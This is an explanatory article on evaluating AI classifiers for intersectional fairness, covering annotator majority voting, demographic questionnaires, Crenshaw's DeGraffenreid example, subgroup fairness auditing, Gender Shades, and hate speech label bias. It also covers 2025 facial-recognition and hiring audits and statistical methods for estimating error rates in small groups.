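# Intersectional subgroups in the fairness evaluation of AI classifiers, and what demographic questionnaires leave out

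## Intersectional groups, annotators and labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as comments into toxic or acceptable. Developers check whether a classifier is fair by comparing its errors between demographic groups. The simplest check looks at one demographic attribute at a time, such as gender, age or ethnicity. An intersectional group consists of people who share values of two or more attributes, for example Black women aged 18 to 27. A classifier can perform very poorly for such a group even when its results for women, for Black people and for young adults all look acceptable.

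The American law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) to describe how courts mishandled discrimination claims by Black women. Machine learning researchers later applied it both to the people being classified and to the annotators whose opinions are used to train classifiers.

### How labels become a classifier

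Developers collect items, pay annotators (also called raters) to label them, combine the several labels on each item into one, and train a program to predict that label. They hold back some of the labelled items for testing. The test score therefore measures agreement with the combined labels, and any information lost in combining them is missing from both the training data and the test.

Majority voting probably does little harm when annotators are labelling spam or parts of speech. It is more of a problem for subjective labels, because informed people can disagree about whether a post is offensive without any of them being mistaken. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) analysed one such dataset, HateXplain, in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. Three crowdworkers labelled each of its 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two chose hate speech and one chose offensive, majority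 voting labels the post hate speech and discards the third annotator's view. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

A group's influence on a majority-vote label depends on its share of the annotator pool. Suppose that a tenth of the annotators belong to one group, that all of them find a certain kind of post hateful, and that nobody else does. If three annotators are drawn at random, the post is labelled "hateful" only when at least two come from that group, which happens 2.8% of the time. Even if the group makes up a third of the pool, this happens only 26% of the time.

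Real disagreements are less clear-cut than that. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on HateXplain's majority labels, it matched them on about 80% of the test posts where annotators had agreed and on 58% of those where they had not. Part of this gap surely arises because a two-to-one label might have gone the other way with three different annotators, and a classifier can't predict which annotators were assigned. The posts that split annotators between hate speech and offensive give better evidence about why they disagreed. Annotators had also marked the words that decided their labels, and in 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts, the marked words overlapped by more than half, which carelessness explains poorly. But HateXplain has no demographic data on its annotators, so it can't show whether the outvoted ones had anything in common.

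Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, analysed a sentiment dataset that included demographic information on its 1,481 annotators. They measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), so many White annotators were also outvoted. The analysis took one attribute at a time, so it could not have shown whether Black women were outvoted more often than Black men. It also excluded sparse groups, meaning groups with too few people or labels for a reliable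 estimate. The cutoff was 50 annotators, which removed four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators, two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator, among others.

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, borrows a distinction between prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators to apply one fixed definition, and descriptive guidelines, which invite them to give their own view. Majority voting makes sense when a platform wants its written rule applied, but if researchers want to learn what people find hateful, a single label discards the range of views they set out to collect. Of the 135 datasets, 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in extra annotators, and nine deleted the items on which annotators disagreed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which compares ways to combine labels across 40 datasets, reports that majority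 voting was still the dominant strategy.

### What a demographic questionnaire records

Researchers need to know who the annotators are to tell whose views a vote removes, and they usually collect this information with a short form. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) gave an optional survey to 252 raters who judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. It covered race or ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, age group and education. The three age bands were Gen Z, Millennial, and Gen X and older. The eight ethnicity categories ranged from 48 White raters down to 10 Indigenous raters and 7 under "other", and 44 people gave no answer.

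*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) used a longer demographic questionnaire with a much smaller group of seven annotators, who also reported their income, household size and religion. For both ethnicity and sexual orientation, one annotator chose "prefer not to say" and another chose "not listed".

Researchers build an intersectional group, such as Black women aged 18 to 27, by crossing the answers to separate questions on these forms, so the group can be no finer than the options under each question. Homan and colleagues counted South Asian raters separately from other Asian raters, while Prabhakaran and colleagues used one Asian group. An option or analysis group is a coarse category if it combines people whose relevant experiences differ, and no later analysis can separate them.

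A demographic questionnaire also leaves out anything its designers did not think to ask about. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, found that gender, age and ethnicity predicted the ratings. It names raters' socio-cultural background among many other factors that could affect the ratings.

Often annotators were given no demographic form, or none was published. Wang and colleagues found no annotator demographics for 78 of their 135 datasets. Age and gender were each reported for 33 datasets, and sexual orientation for six. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 and found socio-demographic details substantially underreported. For subjective tasks, they recommend reporting characteristics such as age, gender, nation of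 residence, nation of origin and political orientation. Their examples don't include ethnicity, so a paper could report all five without showing whether any annotator was a Black woman.

Whether outsiders can check how an intersectional group voted also depends on what the dataset's creators publish. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four kinds of dataset: those that contain only the final label, those that give the share of annotators behind each label, those that give every annotator's labels anonymously, and those that add the annotators' demographics. Only the fourth kind allows the check.

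### Whose demographics?

Demographic attributes can describe the person who writes a text, the people it is about, or the annotator who labels it, and two studies described as intersectional may differ in whose attributes they examine. For example, a young Black woman may write a post about trans men on a social network, and an older South Asian man may label it as training data for the network's toxicity filter.

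A content filter judges the writer, whose post disappears if the filter errs. A hiring classifier judges the applicant. Assessing fairness for the people judged means comparing how the classifier treats different groups of them. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), drawing on intersectionality theory, requires fairness to hold for combinations of protected attributes.

When a text is about trans men, their attributes enter the dataset through labels for the target of an attack. Wang and colleagues found 24 datasets in which annotators had to pick exactly one of several target categories, and they point out that such a scheme cannot adequately express intersectional identities. If the categories were "religion" and "gender", annotators would have to file a post attacking Muslim women under only one of them.

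The attributes of annotators, the people who label the posts, matter because their judgement becomes part of what the filter reproduces. A company could recruit a perfectly balanced pool of annotators and still ship a filter that wrongly removes posts by Black women. A filter could also have equal error rates for every group of writers when measured against labels that came mostly from one group of annotators.

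The roles affect one another. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, cites research in which annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. Homan and colleagues describe an exchange in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees; 70% of the Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. Averaging over all conversations could hide a difference like that, because most of them are about something else.

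### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Crenshaw was writing about people whom an institution judges, in this case an employer and then a court. Her first example is a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors (GM) and their union.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, GM's St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman, as a janitor. It had employed other women in the "cushion room", where workers made seats and upholstery, but no Black women. In 1970 and 1971 together, GM hired 17 Black women for hourly production jobs. It hired no more until 1973, when it hired 137. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 under a "last hired, first fired" rule. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.

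The plaintiffs claimed that the seniority rule carried GM's earlier discrimination forward. Each said she would have applied between 1965 and 1967 if not for GM's practices, and a worker hired then would have had enough seniority to survive the layoff. They sued on behalf of Black women as a class.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that the complaint could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He knew of no decision that made Black women a specially protected class. He thought combining the two protections would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had not intended. He also worried about new protected groups "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". He had some reason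 to worry, because combinations multiply quickly, and anyone who audits a classifier by subgroup has the same problem.

So the court considered the sex and race claims separately. On sex, it held, among other things, that the seniority system had no past sex discrimination to perpetuate because GM had hired women before the Act took effect, though those women were white. On race, it accepted that the plaintiffs had a viable claim but wanted them to join another suit against GM, *Mosley*. They objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. Crenshaw notes that the *Mosley* plaintiffs later won in part, and that the seniority system never came up in their case.

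The plant hired white women in the cushion room, and it hired Black men. Checking separately whether it hired women and whether it hired Black workers therefore gives a correct yes both times, even if it hired almost no Black women. Neither check counts Black women separately, and that count is what would show the plaintiffs' injury. In Crenshaw's reading, white women's experience had come to define sex discrimination and Black men's experience race discrimination, so Black women were protected only where their experience coincided with one of the two.

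The case is not a clean precedent for the trial judge's view, because the appeal judges wrote that they did "not subscribe entirely" to his reasoning. They upheld the dismissal of the seniority claims on different grounds, citing two new Supreme Court decisions that protected neutral seniority systems even when these preserved the effects of discrimination from before the Act. They sent the race claim back. Crenshaw acknowledges that other courts had accepted Black women's combined claims.

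In her second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, the court made the opposite mistake. It decided that Moore, who complained of discrimination as a Black woman, could not represent all women, so she could not use the company's overall statistics on women. She had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone. That group was so sparse that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought the company up to the expected level, and the court declined to find discrimination on that basis.

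### Social structures and interaction effects

Crenshaw argues that discrimination against Black women can take several forms. They may suffer it much as white women do or as Black men do, and often they suffer both together. Sometimes they suffer it "as Black women", in a form that is not the sum of the other two. She compares this to a traffic intersection, the image that gave the idea its name, where a collision can involve cars from any side or from several at once. The comparison helps her answer an objection she raises herself, that it is contradictory to say Black women are harmed in one case by being treated like white women and in another by being treated as too different from them. She replies that the contradiction comes from assuming that discrimination runs in only one direction.

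Crenshaw uses the image of a basement to make a claim about how institutions work. People in the basement stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom. A hatch in the ceiling opens for people who can say they would be upstairs if not for one trait, so it helps those already near the top. She supports the claim with court rulings and the history of feminist and civil rights politics.

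The statistical literature uses "intersectionality" in a narrower sense. Homan and colleagues, citing Crenshaw, describe it as several demographic predictors interacting to produce effects that no single predictor explains. They also mention its roots in a theory of power, but their models estimate the interaction. An interaction effect is the difference between a combined group's actual result and the result predicted by adding up the separate effects of its attributes.

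In a hypothetical example, white men label 20% of a set of conversations "unsafe". Being a woman adds 10 percentage points to that rate, and being Black adds another 10.

| | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 30% |
| Women | 30% | 40% predicted, 55% observed |

The prediction for Black women is 20 + 10 + 10 = 40%. If they actually label 55% of the conversations unsafe, the interaction effect is 55 − 40 = 15 points. If they label only 30% unsafe, the effect is negative, at 30 − 40 = −10 points.

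The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Analysts of yes-or-no labels often add effects in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of "unsafe" divided by the chance of "not unsafe") rather than percentage points. On that scale, the same three starting figures give a prediction of about 42% for Black women, and the unexplained part shrinks to about 13 percentage points. A small interaction can appear on one scale and not on the other.

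Either the structural or the statistical claim can be true without the other. Suppose the table showed a hiring classifier's wrongful rejection rates, with Black women at exactly 40%. The interaction effect would be zero, yet the classifier would wrongly reject Black women twice as often as white men, which Crenshaw would count among the combined harms she describes. Conversely, a 15-point interaction among raters is not by itself evidence of oppression. It might reflect shared experience of abuse, or it might arise because the Black women in the sample are younger than the other raters.

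*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of AI fairness research, found that many papers citing the literature on intersectionality reduce it to fairness between subgroups and leave out power. One simply joined the ethnicity and marital status columns into a new variable. The criticism is fair, and an interaction term is a poor summary of Crenshaw's argument. Still, the women in St. Louis needed somebody to count Black women separately before a court could recognize what had happened to them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that, for classifiers, counting subgroups separately means estimating statistics for smaller and smaller groups, with increasing uncertainty.

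## How a classifier can pass on each attribute and fail on a combination

Suppose that 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for a job. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 accepted | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
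| Total | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

A classifier can accept half of the men and half of the women who apply, and half of the Black and half of the white applicants, yet accept no Black women and no white men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce the problem, which it names after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

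A less extreme classifier can also pass both checks, for example by accepting 70 of the Black men, 30 of the Black women, 30 of the white men and 70 of the white women. Adding attributes allows more failures to go undetected. With three yes-or-no attributes, a classifier that accepts only people who have an odd number of them can pass a check on every pair of attributes, even though it accepts everyone in four of the eight full combinations and nobody in the other four.

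Error rates can match across races and across genders in the same way, even when they differ between combinations of the two. Suppose half of the applicants in every cell of the table are qualified. The classifier then accepts all of the unqualified Black men and white women, and none of the unqualified Black women and white men. Its false positive rate (the share of unqualified people it accepts) is 50% for each race and each gender.

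### Weighting unfairness by group size

Statistical parity is the requirement that a classifier accept the same share of every group. Kearns and colleagues extend it from a few broad groups to a long list that can include intersectional ones. A classifier D passes if, for every group g on the list,

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

- α(g) is the share of the whole population that belongs to g.
- β(g) is the gap, in either direction, between the overall acceptance rate and the rate for g: |Pr[D = 1] − Pr[D = 1 | g]|.
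- γ is a limit between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses.

In the job example, men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all have a gap of zero, so the product is zero for each group. Each of the four combinations has α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, so the product is 0.125. With γ set at 0.01, the classifier passes if the auditor checks only single-attribute groups and fails if the auditor also checks the combinations.

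The version for false positives covers only people whom the classifier should reject, meaning those with true label y = 0. Here α(g) is the share of the population that is in g and has y = 0, and β(g) is the gap between the overall false positive rate and the rate for g. For a toxicity filter, a positive is a post that the filter flags, so a false positive is an acceptable post that it removes.

The true label usually comes from annotators, so their mistakes also affect the weighting. If they label a group's harmless posts as toxic, α(g) excludes those posts, and the group's remaining errors get less weight.

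Multiplying the gap by group size lets a classifier treat small groups much worse than large ones and still pass. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product equals the difference between the share of the population that is in g and accepted and the share expected if acceptance had nothing to do with g. Multiplied by the number of applicants, this gives the number of missing or surplus acceptances. With 10,000 applicants and γ = 0.01, the classifier may leave any group up to 100 acceptances short. For a group of 5,000 people, that is a gap of two percentage points. If the classifier accepts half of all applicants, a group of 200 would be expected to get 100 acceptances, so the classifier can reject everyone in the group and still pass. With a group of fewer than 100 people, the classifier can't exceed the limit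 whatever it decides.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the definition allows an auditor to ignore very small groups. They write that some such allowance is necessary because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. An auditor can choose a smaller γ, but under their bounds, halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as much data. The allowance is statistically reasonable, but it makes a pass very weak evidence about a group as small as trans South Asians.

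### Searching for the worst-treated group

An auditor can't demand fairness for every possible set of people, because someone could always look at an imperfect classifier's results and group together the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a rule about protected attributes can describe, such as "Black, female and under 28".

The number of groups to check still grows quickly with the number of attributes. If a rule can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 59,049 rules, which a computer can check one by one. With twenty attributes there are about 3.5 billion, and the search becomes unmanageable. The amount of data needed grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, because weighting by group size makes disparities in tiny groups count for little.

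Kearns and colleagues showed that auditing is essentially a prediction problem, and used this to work out when a search can avoid checking every group. In the job example, guessing predicts the decisions correctly half the time, and so does any rule that uses only race or only gender. But the rule "accepted if a Black man, otherwise rejected" is right for 300 of the 400 applicants, since it errs only on the white women. When a classifier accepts half of all applicants, any group it treats differently yields a rule that beats guessing, and any such rule points to a group that the classifier treats differently.

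Computer scientists already knew that this kind of prediction problem, called weak agnostic learning, was hard. "Agnostic" means that no rule of the permitted form has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" means that the learner only has to beat guessing by some margin. Kearns and colleagues proved, under assumptions that were standard in complexity theory at the time, that for some populations no algorithm can reliably find the mistreated group in polynomial time, meaning time that doesn't explode as the number of attributes grows. This holds even for simple rules that join attributes with "and".

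The proof shows only that the problem is hard in the worst case, and ordinary learning methods such as logistic regression often do well on such problems. An auditor can use one of these methods to look for a mistreated group. If the method finds a group, anybody can verify the result by counting. If it finds none, the classifier may be fair or the method may have missed a group.

Němeček and colleagues remove that ambiguity with an exact optimization solver, which is guaranteed to find the worst group on the list if it finishes but can take exponentially long. They also object to the groups that Kearns and colleagues searched in practice, each of which consists of everyone whose weighted score on the protected attributes exceeds a cutoff. Such a group can combine parts of several recognizable groups, which makes it hard to know what to do about it. They prefer groups defined by rules that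 join conditions on the attributes with "and".

Both teams also use the search in training. Kearns and colleagues frame it as a game in which a Learner proposes a classifier, an Auditor finds the group it treats worst, and the Learner adjusts. On a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, this produced classifiers with useful accuracy and approximately equal false positive rates across the groups. Methods that equalize one attribute at a time don't guarantee fairness across combinations. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common fairness algorithms frequently met their single-attribute targets while substantially violating fairness for intersectional groups.

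### Gender Shades and its follow-ups

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known measurement of this problem in commercial products. It tested three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The tests took place in April and May 2017, so the results are for products that are no longer available.

Existing test sets were of little use for evaluating combined groups. In one US government benchmark of 500 people, only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their skin tones and for the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer.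 Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers used skin type rather than race because skin tone varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. They labelled everyone male or female based on names, titles and appearance.

The table gives the share of each group's faces that each program got wrong. The paper calls this one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures are consistent with each other only if they are the share of a group's faces misclassified. The last row adds two gaps to the error rate for lighter men, one between lighter men and lighter women and the other between lighter men and darker men.

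| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All lighter faces | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| All darker faces | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker women, predicted by adding | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |

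Unlike in the job example, single-attribute checks would have revealed a problem here, because every program did worse on women than on men and worse on darker faces than on lighter ones. The checks would also have pointed to the right group, but they would not have shown how bad the problem was. The interaction effect is about 13 percentage points for Microsoft, 29 for Face++ and 16 for IBM. Face++ is the most striking of the three because it did as well on darker men as on lighter men, and its 16.5% error rate on darker faces came almost entirely from women.

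Differences in photo quality don't seem to fully explain the pattern, although the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the parliament included both lighter and darker members. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker women. They suggested that skin tone might go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the programs' training data, but did not conclude that skin tone itself was the cause.

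In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and error rates for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Each company's error rate was still highest for darker women, at about 17% for IBM. The retest also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos 22.5%, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%. Being named in the first audit may well explain why the original three companies had lower error rates for darker women, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown how much those two had improved without being named.

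Later tests found failures that an audit by skin type and binary gender, such as *Gender Shades*, could not have revealed. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 audit by Scheuerman and colleagues in which products from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested Amazon's Rekognition on faces sorted by attractiveness, gender and ethnicity. Rekognition scored 100% on "attractive" women and about 89% on "unattractive" women, with a sharper drop for "unattractive" Asian women. Black faces fared comparatively well.

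### Tweets that annotators call hateful

For text, the imbalance can enter before anyone trains a classifier. Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, examined a public collection of 99,996 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as abusive, hateful or normal, among other things to see whether race and gender interact. (About 8,000 turned out to be duplicates, which they removed.)

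The dataset has no information about who wrote the tweets, so the researchers inferred race, gender and party from the language. For race, they used a model of African American and white English built from 59 million tweets whose locations other researchers had matched to US census data. For gender and party, they trained their own models. They explain that the result measures whether a tweet's language resembles that of a group and does not identify the author.

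Tweets with African American features were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labeled "abusive", and gender made little difference. Tweets that resembled the language of African American men were up to 77% more likely to be labeled "hateful", while those that resembled the language of African American women were only slightly more likely to get that label than white tweets. Adding political party to the model didn't change these results. The disparity in "hateful" labels therefore mainly affected one combination of race and gender, a different one from that in *Gender Shades*.

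Kim and colleagues advise against taking the 77% figure at face value. Their gender model was right about 70% of the time. Random errors would normally shrink the measured difference between groups, so the true effect would be larger. But the errors may not be random. If the model tends to classify aggressively worded tweets as male, annotators will label more of the "male" tweets hateful because of their wording, whatever the writer's gender. The study also has no independent judgement of which tweets deserved the label. The result for race is much larger and harder to explain by measurement error, though the dataset's definition of "abusive" mentions profanity, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how often people swear.

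In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) similarly found that annotators labelled tweets as hateful or offensive disproportionately often when the language was African American, masculine, or both. They also found that classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the bias. Balancing the training data made the classifiers fairer by gender but not by race. An audit that measured false positives against the original labels would have missed much of this bias, because it would have counted the classifier as correct whenever it agreed with the annotators.

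### Audits from 2025

Few audits report results for combined groups, and Němeček and colleagues write that recent ones mostly ignore intersections. For example, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes a study of one company's hiring models, which had assessed about 400,000 candidates. Black candidates did 0.93 times as well as white candidates, and women did 0.98 times as well as men. Both ratios are well above the four-fifths ratio that US regulators use as a warning sign. These ratios are consistent with almost equal treatment of Black women, but also with much worse treatment.

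The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is a more informative audit. It evaluates the Cognitec program that British police use to compare a photograph of an unknown person with custody photos. The program returns the people whose resemblance to the photograph exceeds a threshold. It makes a false positive when it returns somebody even though the unknown person isn't in the database. The laboratory ran 3,914 such searches, using photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images balanced by gender and ethnicity.

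At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. By ethnicity, it was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Black women had the highest rate in the audit's published comparisons, 9.9%, as these figures would suggest. But the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, below the average for men, even though Black people had the highest rate of the three ethnic groups. A police force that knew only the figures by ethnicity would have overestimated the risk for Black men and badly underestimated it for Black women.

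The published averages also allow a rough estimate for Asian people of between 5% and 6% for men and a little under 3% for women. This assumes about the same number of searches per volunteer and leaves out the 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity. If the estimate is right, the gender gap was reversed for Asian people. The laboratory doesn't list this difference as statistically significant, and with around 50 people in each group it could be chance.

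The choice of threshold changes which people the errors affect. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the program found the right person in only 92% of the searches where that person was in the database, compared with nearly 100% when no threshold applied. The rate at 0.9 was 98% for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. A missed match may help a suspect or deprive a victim of a lead, whereas a false positive puts an uninvolved person from the custody database in front of an investigator.

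The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a success rate above 99% at the setting police actually used, so that setting can't have been 0.9. It acknowledges that at this setting the program is more likely to wrongly return people from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Police run about 25,000 searches a month, and the Home Office stresses that a trained operator and an investigator check every match. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully pressed to use the system, despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

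The Cognitec version was also out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear improvements that the US standards institute NIST measured in the company's later versions. In NIST's evaluation, West African women aged 65 and over had the most errors. In the British test, people aged 42 to 76 had the lowest false positive rate of any age band, at 0.1%. The two tests used different versions and different photographs, so they don't contradict each other, but the British age figures would have been a poor guide to where NIST found the most errors.

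Webster cites two earlier audits of general-purpose AI systems that rate résumés, and Black men did worst in both. In one, by Wilson and Caliskan, models preferred résumés with white-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests, with the strongest bias against Black men. In the other, by An and colleagues, several leading language models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. An auditor who had learned from *Gender Shades* to look for harm to Black women would have missed the harm to Black men.

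Webster then tested eight widely used AI platforms on matched fictitious résumés. Some platforms marked candidates down for any demographic signal, and others treated the same identity differently depending on the job. No group consistently fared worst, so no one could have predicted from single attributes where the worst result would occur.

In a second experiment, Webster gave the platforms résumés that didn't suit the job. Several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased failed to tell relevant experience from irrelevant. They treated groups alike because they hardly distinguished between candidates. Subgroup definitions don't protect against this because, as Kearns and colleagues note, a classifier that accepts everybody, or nobody, satisfies their conditions for every group.

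## Estimating error rates for small groups

Groups shrink quickly as an audit combines more attributes. Three genders, three age bands and five ethnicities make 45 groups, and two more yes-or-no attributes make 180. A test set of 1,800 people would then have ten per group on average, and some groups might be empty. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) crossed race, age and sex in COMPAS, a widely used dataset of criminal defendants, and found no Asian or Native American women under 25.

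Recruiting at random is a slow way to find enough members of a small group. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, an auditor needs 4,600 recruits on average to find 23 members. Almost half the time, 4,600 recruits will include fewer than 23, and an auditor who wants to be 95% sure of reaching that number needs about 6,300. Recruiting directly from the group is much cheaper where possible. Many error rates also use only some of a group's members. If half of the 23 are qualified, for example, the group's false positive rate is calculated from only the unqualified half, about a dozen people.

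### Margins of error and chance gaps

For an error rate p measured on n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the observed error rate is 20%, the margin of error is about ±16 percentage points for a group of 25 people and ±4 for a group of 400. The true rate for the group of 25 could plausibly be from 4% to 36%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the group size, so cutting it to a quarter takes sixteen times as many people.

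The formula fails when the observed error rate is 0% or 100%, because p × (1 − p) is then zero, and so is the margin. For example, a classifier with a true error rate of 11% would make no errors on 25 people about one time in twenty, and the formula would then give a margin of ±0.

Comparing many small groups can also make a fair classifier look unfair. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 20% for each of thirty groups, and an auditor tests it on 25 people from each. The error rates of the best and worst groups will differ by about 33 points on average, by chance alone. A typical result is one error in the best group (4%) and nine in the worst (36%). Significance tests don't remove the problem by themselves. If an auditor tests 180 groups at the usual 5% level and the classifier treats them all identically, about nine will still appear to be treated unfairly.

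Kearns and colleagues limit such false alarms by giving small groups little weight, but this also gives those groups little protection. Other methods try to learn about a small group by using information from outside the group, or at least to determine when nothing can be learned.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a group's own error rate with the rate that related groups predict for it:

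pooled estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate, where w = n / (n + k)

The weight w rises with the number of people n. The constant k equals p(1 − p) / τ², where τ is the typical distance (the standard deviation) between a group's true rate and its prediction, so k is smaller when groups differ more from their predictions.

For example, suppose that adding up the separate effects of race, gender and age predicts an error rate of 20% for young Black women, and that true rates typically lie about 8 points from such predictions. Then k = 0.16 / 0.0064 = 25. If the auditor observes an error rate of 40%, the pooled estimate depends on how many young Black women were in the test:

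| People tested | Errors | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 400 | 160 | 0.94 | 39% |

When the assumptions hold, pooling halves the average squared error for groups of 25 in this example, as much as testing twice as many people would. Pooling also works well for the thirty identical groups. The auditor has to estimate τ from the data, and would find that the groups differ about as much as chance alone predicts. The estimate of τ would then be close to zero, and most of the 33-point gap would disappear.

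The auditor must choose a value to pull each group's estimated error rate towards. Using the overall average shrinks every difference between groups, including the difference between all women and all men. A prediction from the separate attributes mostly preserves differences like that one but shrinks the interaction effect, which is often what an intersectional audit is meant to find.

In *Gender Shades*, the separate effects of gender and skin type predict that Face++ would misclassify 5.9% of darker women, but it misclassified 34.5%. If the audit had included only 25 darker women, found about the same error rate, and used a k of 25, it would have reported about 20%, halfway between the two rates. That is still a bad result for Face++, but it understates the interaction by about half. It would be understated even more if most other groups had error rates close to their predictions, because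 τ would then be small and the estimate for darker women would be pulled further toward 5.9%.

Pooling assumes that groups' error rates differ from their predicted values by broadly similar amounts, and that the auditor has no particular reason to expect any one group to stand out. Homan and colleagues' multilevel model of annotators relies on the same kind of pooling. For a sparse group, a pooled estimate near the prediction is weak evidence that there is no interaction effect, because the method would produce a similar estimate if the effect were real. Publishing the group's raw error rate and size next to the pooled estimate lets readers see how much the group's own data contributed to it.

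### Dirichlet priors

Using a Dirichlet prior is like adding a few imaginary people to the data before counting. The "flat" version adds one for each possible outcome, so if a classifier accepts x of the n people in a group, the estimated acceptance rate is (x + 1) / (n + 2). This is the pooling formula with k = 2 and a predicted rate of 50%.

The prior and the data together determine how plausible each possible acceptance rate is. A computer draws thousands of rates in proportion to their plausibility, and the middle 95% of the draws give a range called a credible interval.

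Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, where a classifier uses US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One group, girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other", had two members in the test data. The standard formula puts their rate of favourable predictions between 19.2 and 20.4 points below everyone else's, an absurdly narrow interval for two people and another case of the ±0 problem. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the gap on many random resamples of the data, gave the same interval. The flat Dirichlet prior gives a range from 19 points below everyone else to 49 points above, which is suitably wide given how little can be learned from two people.

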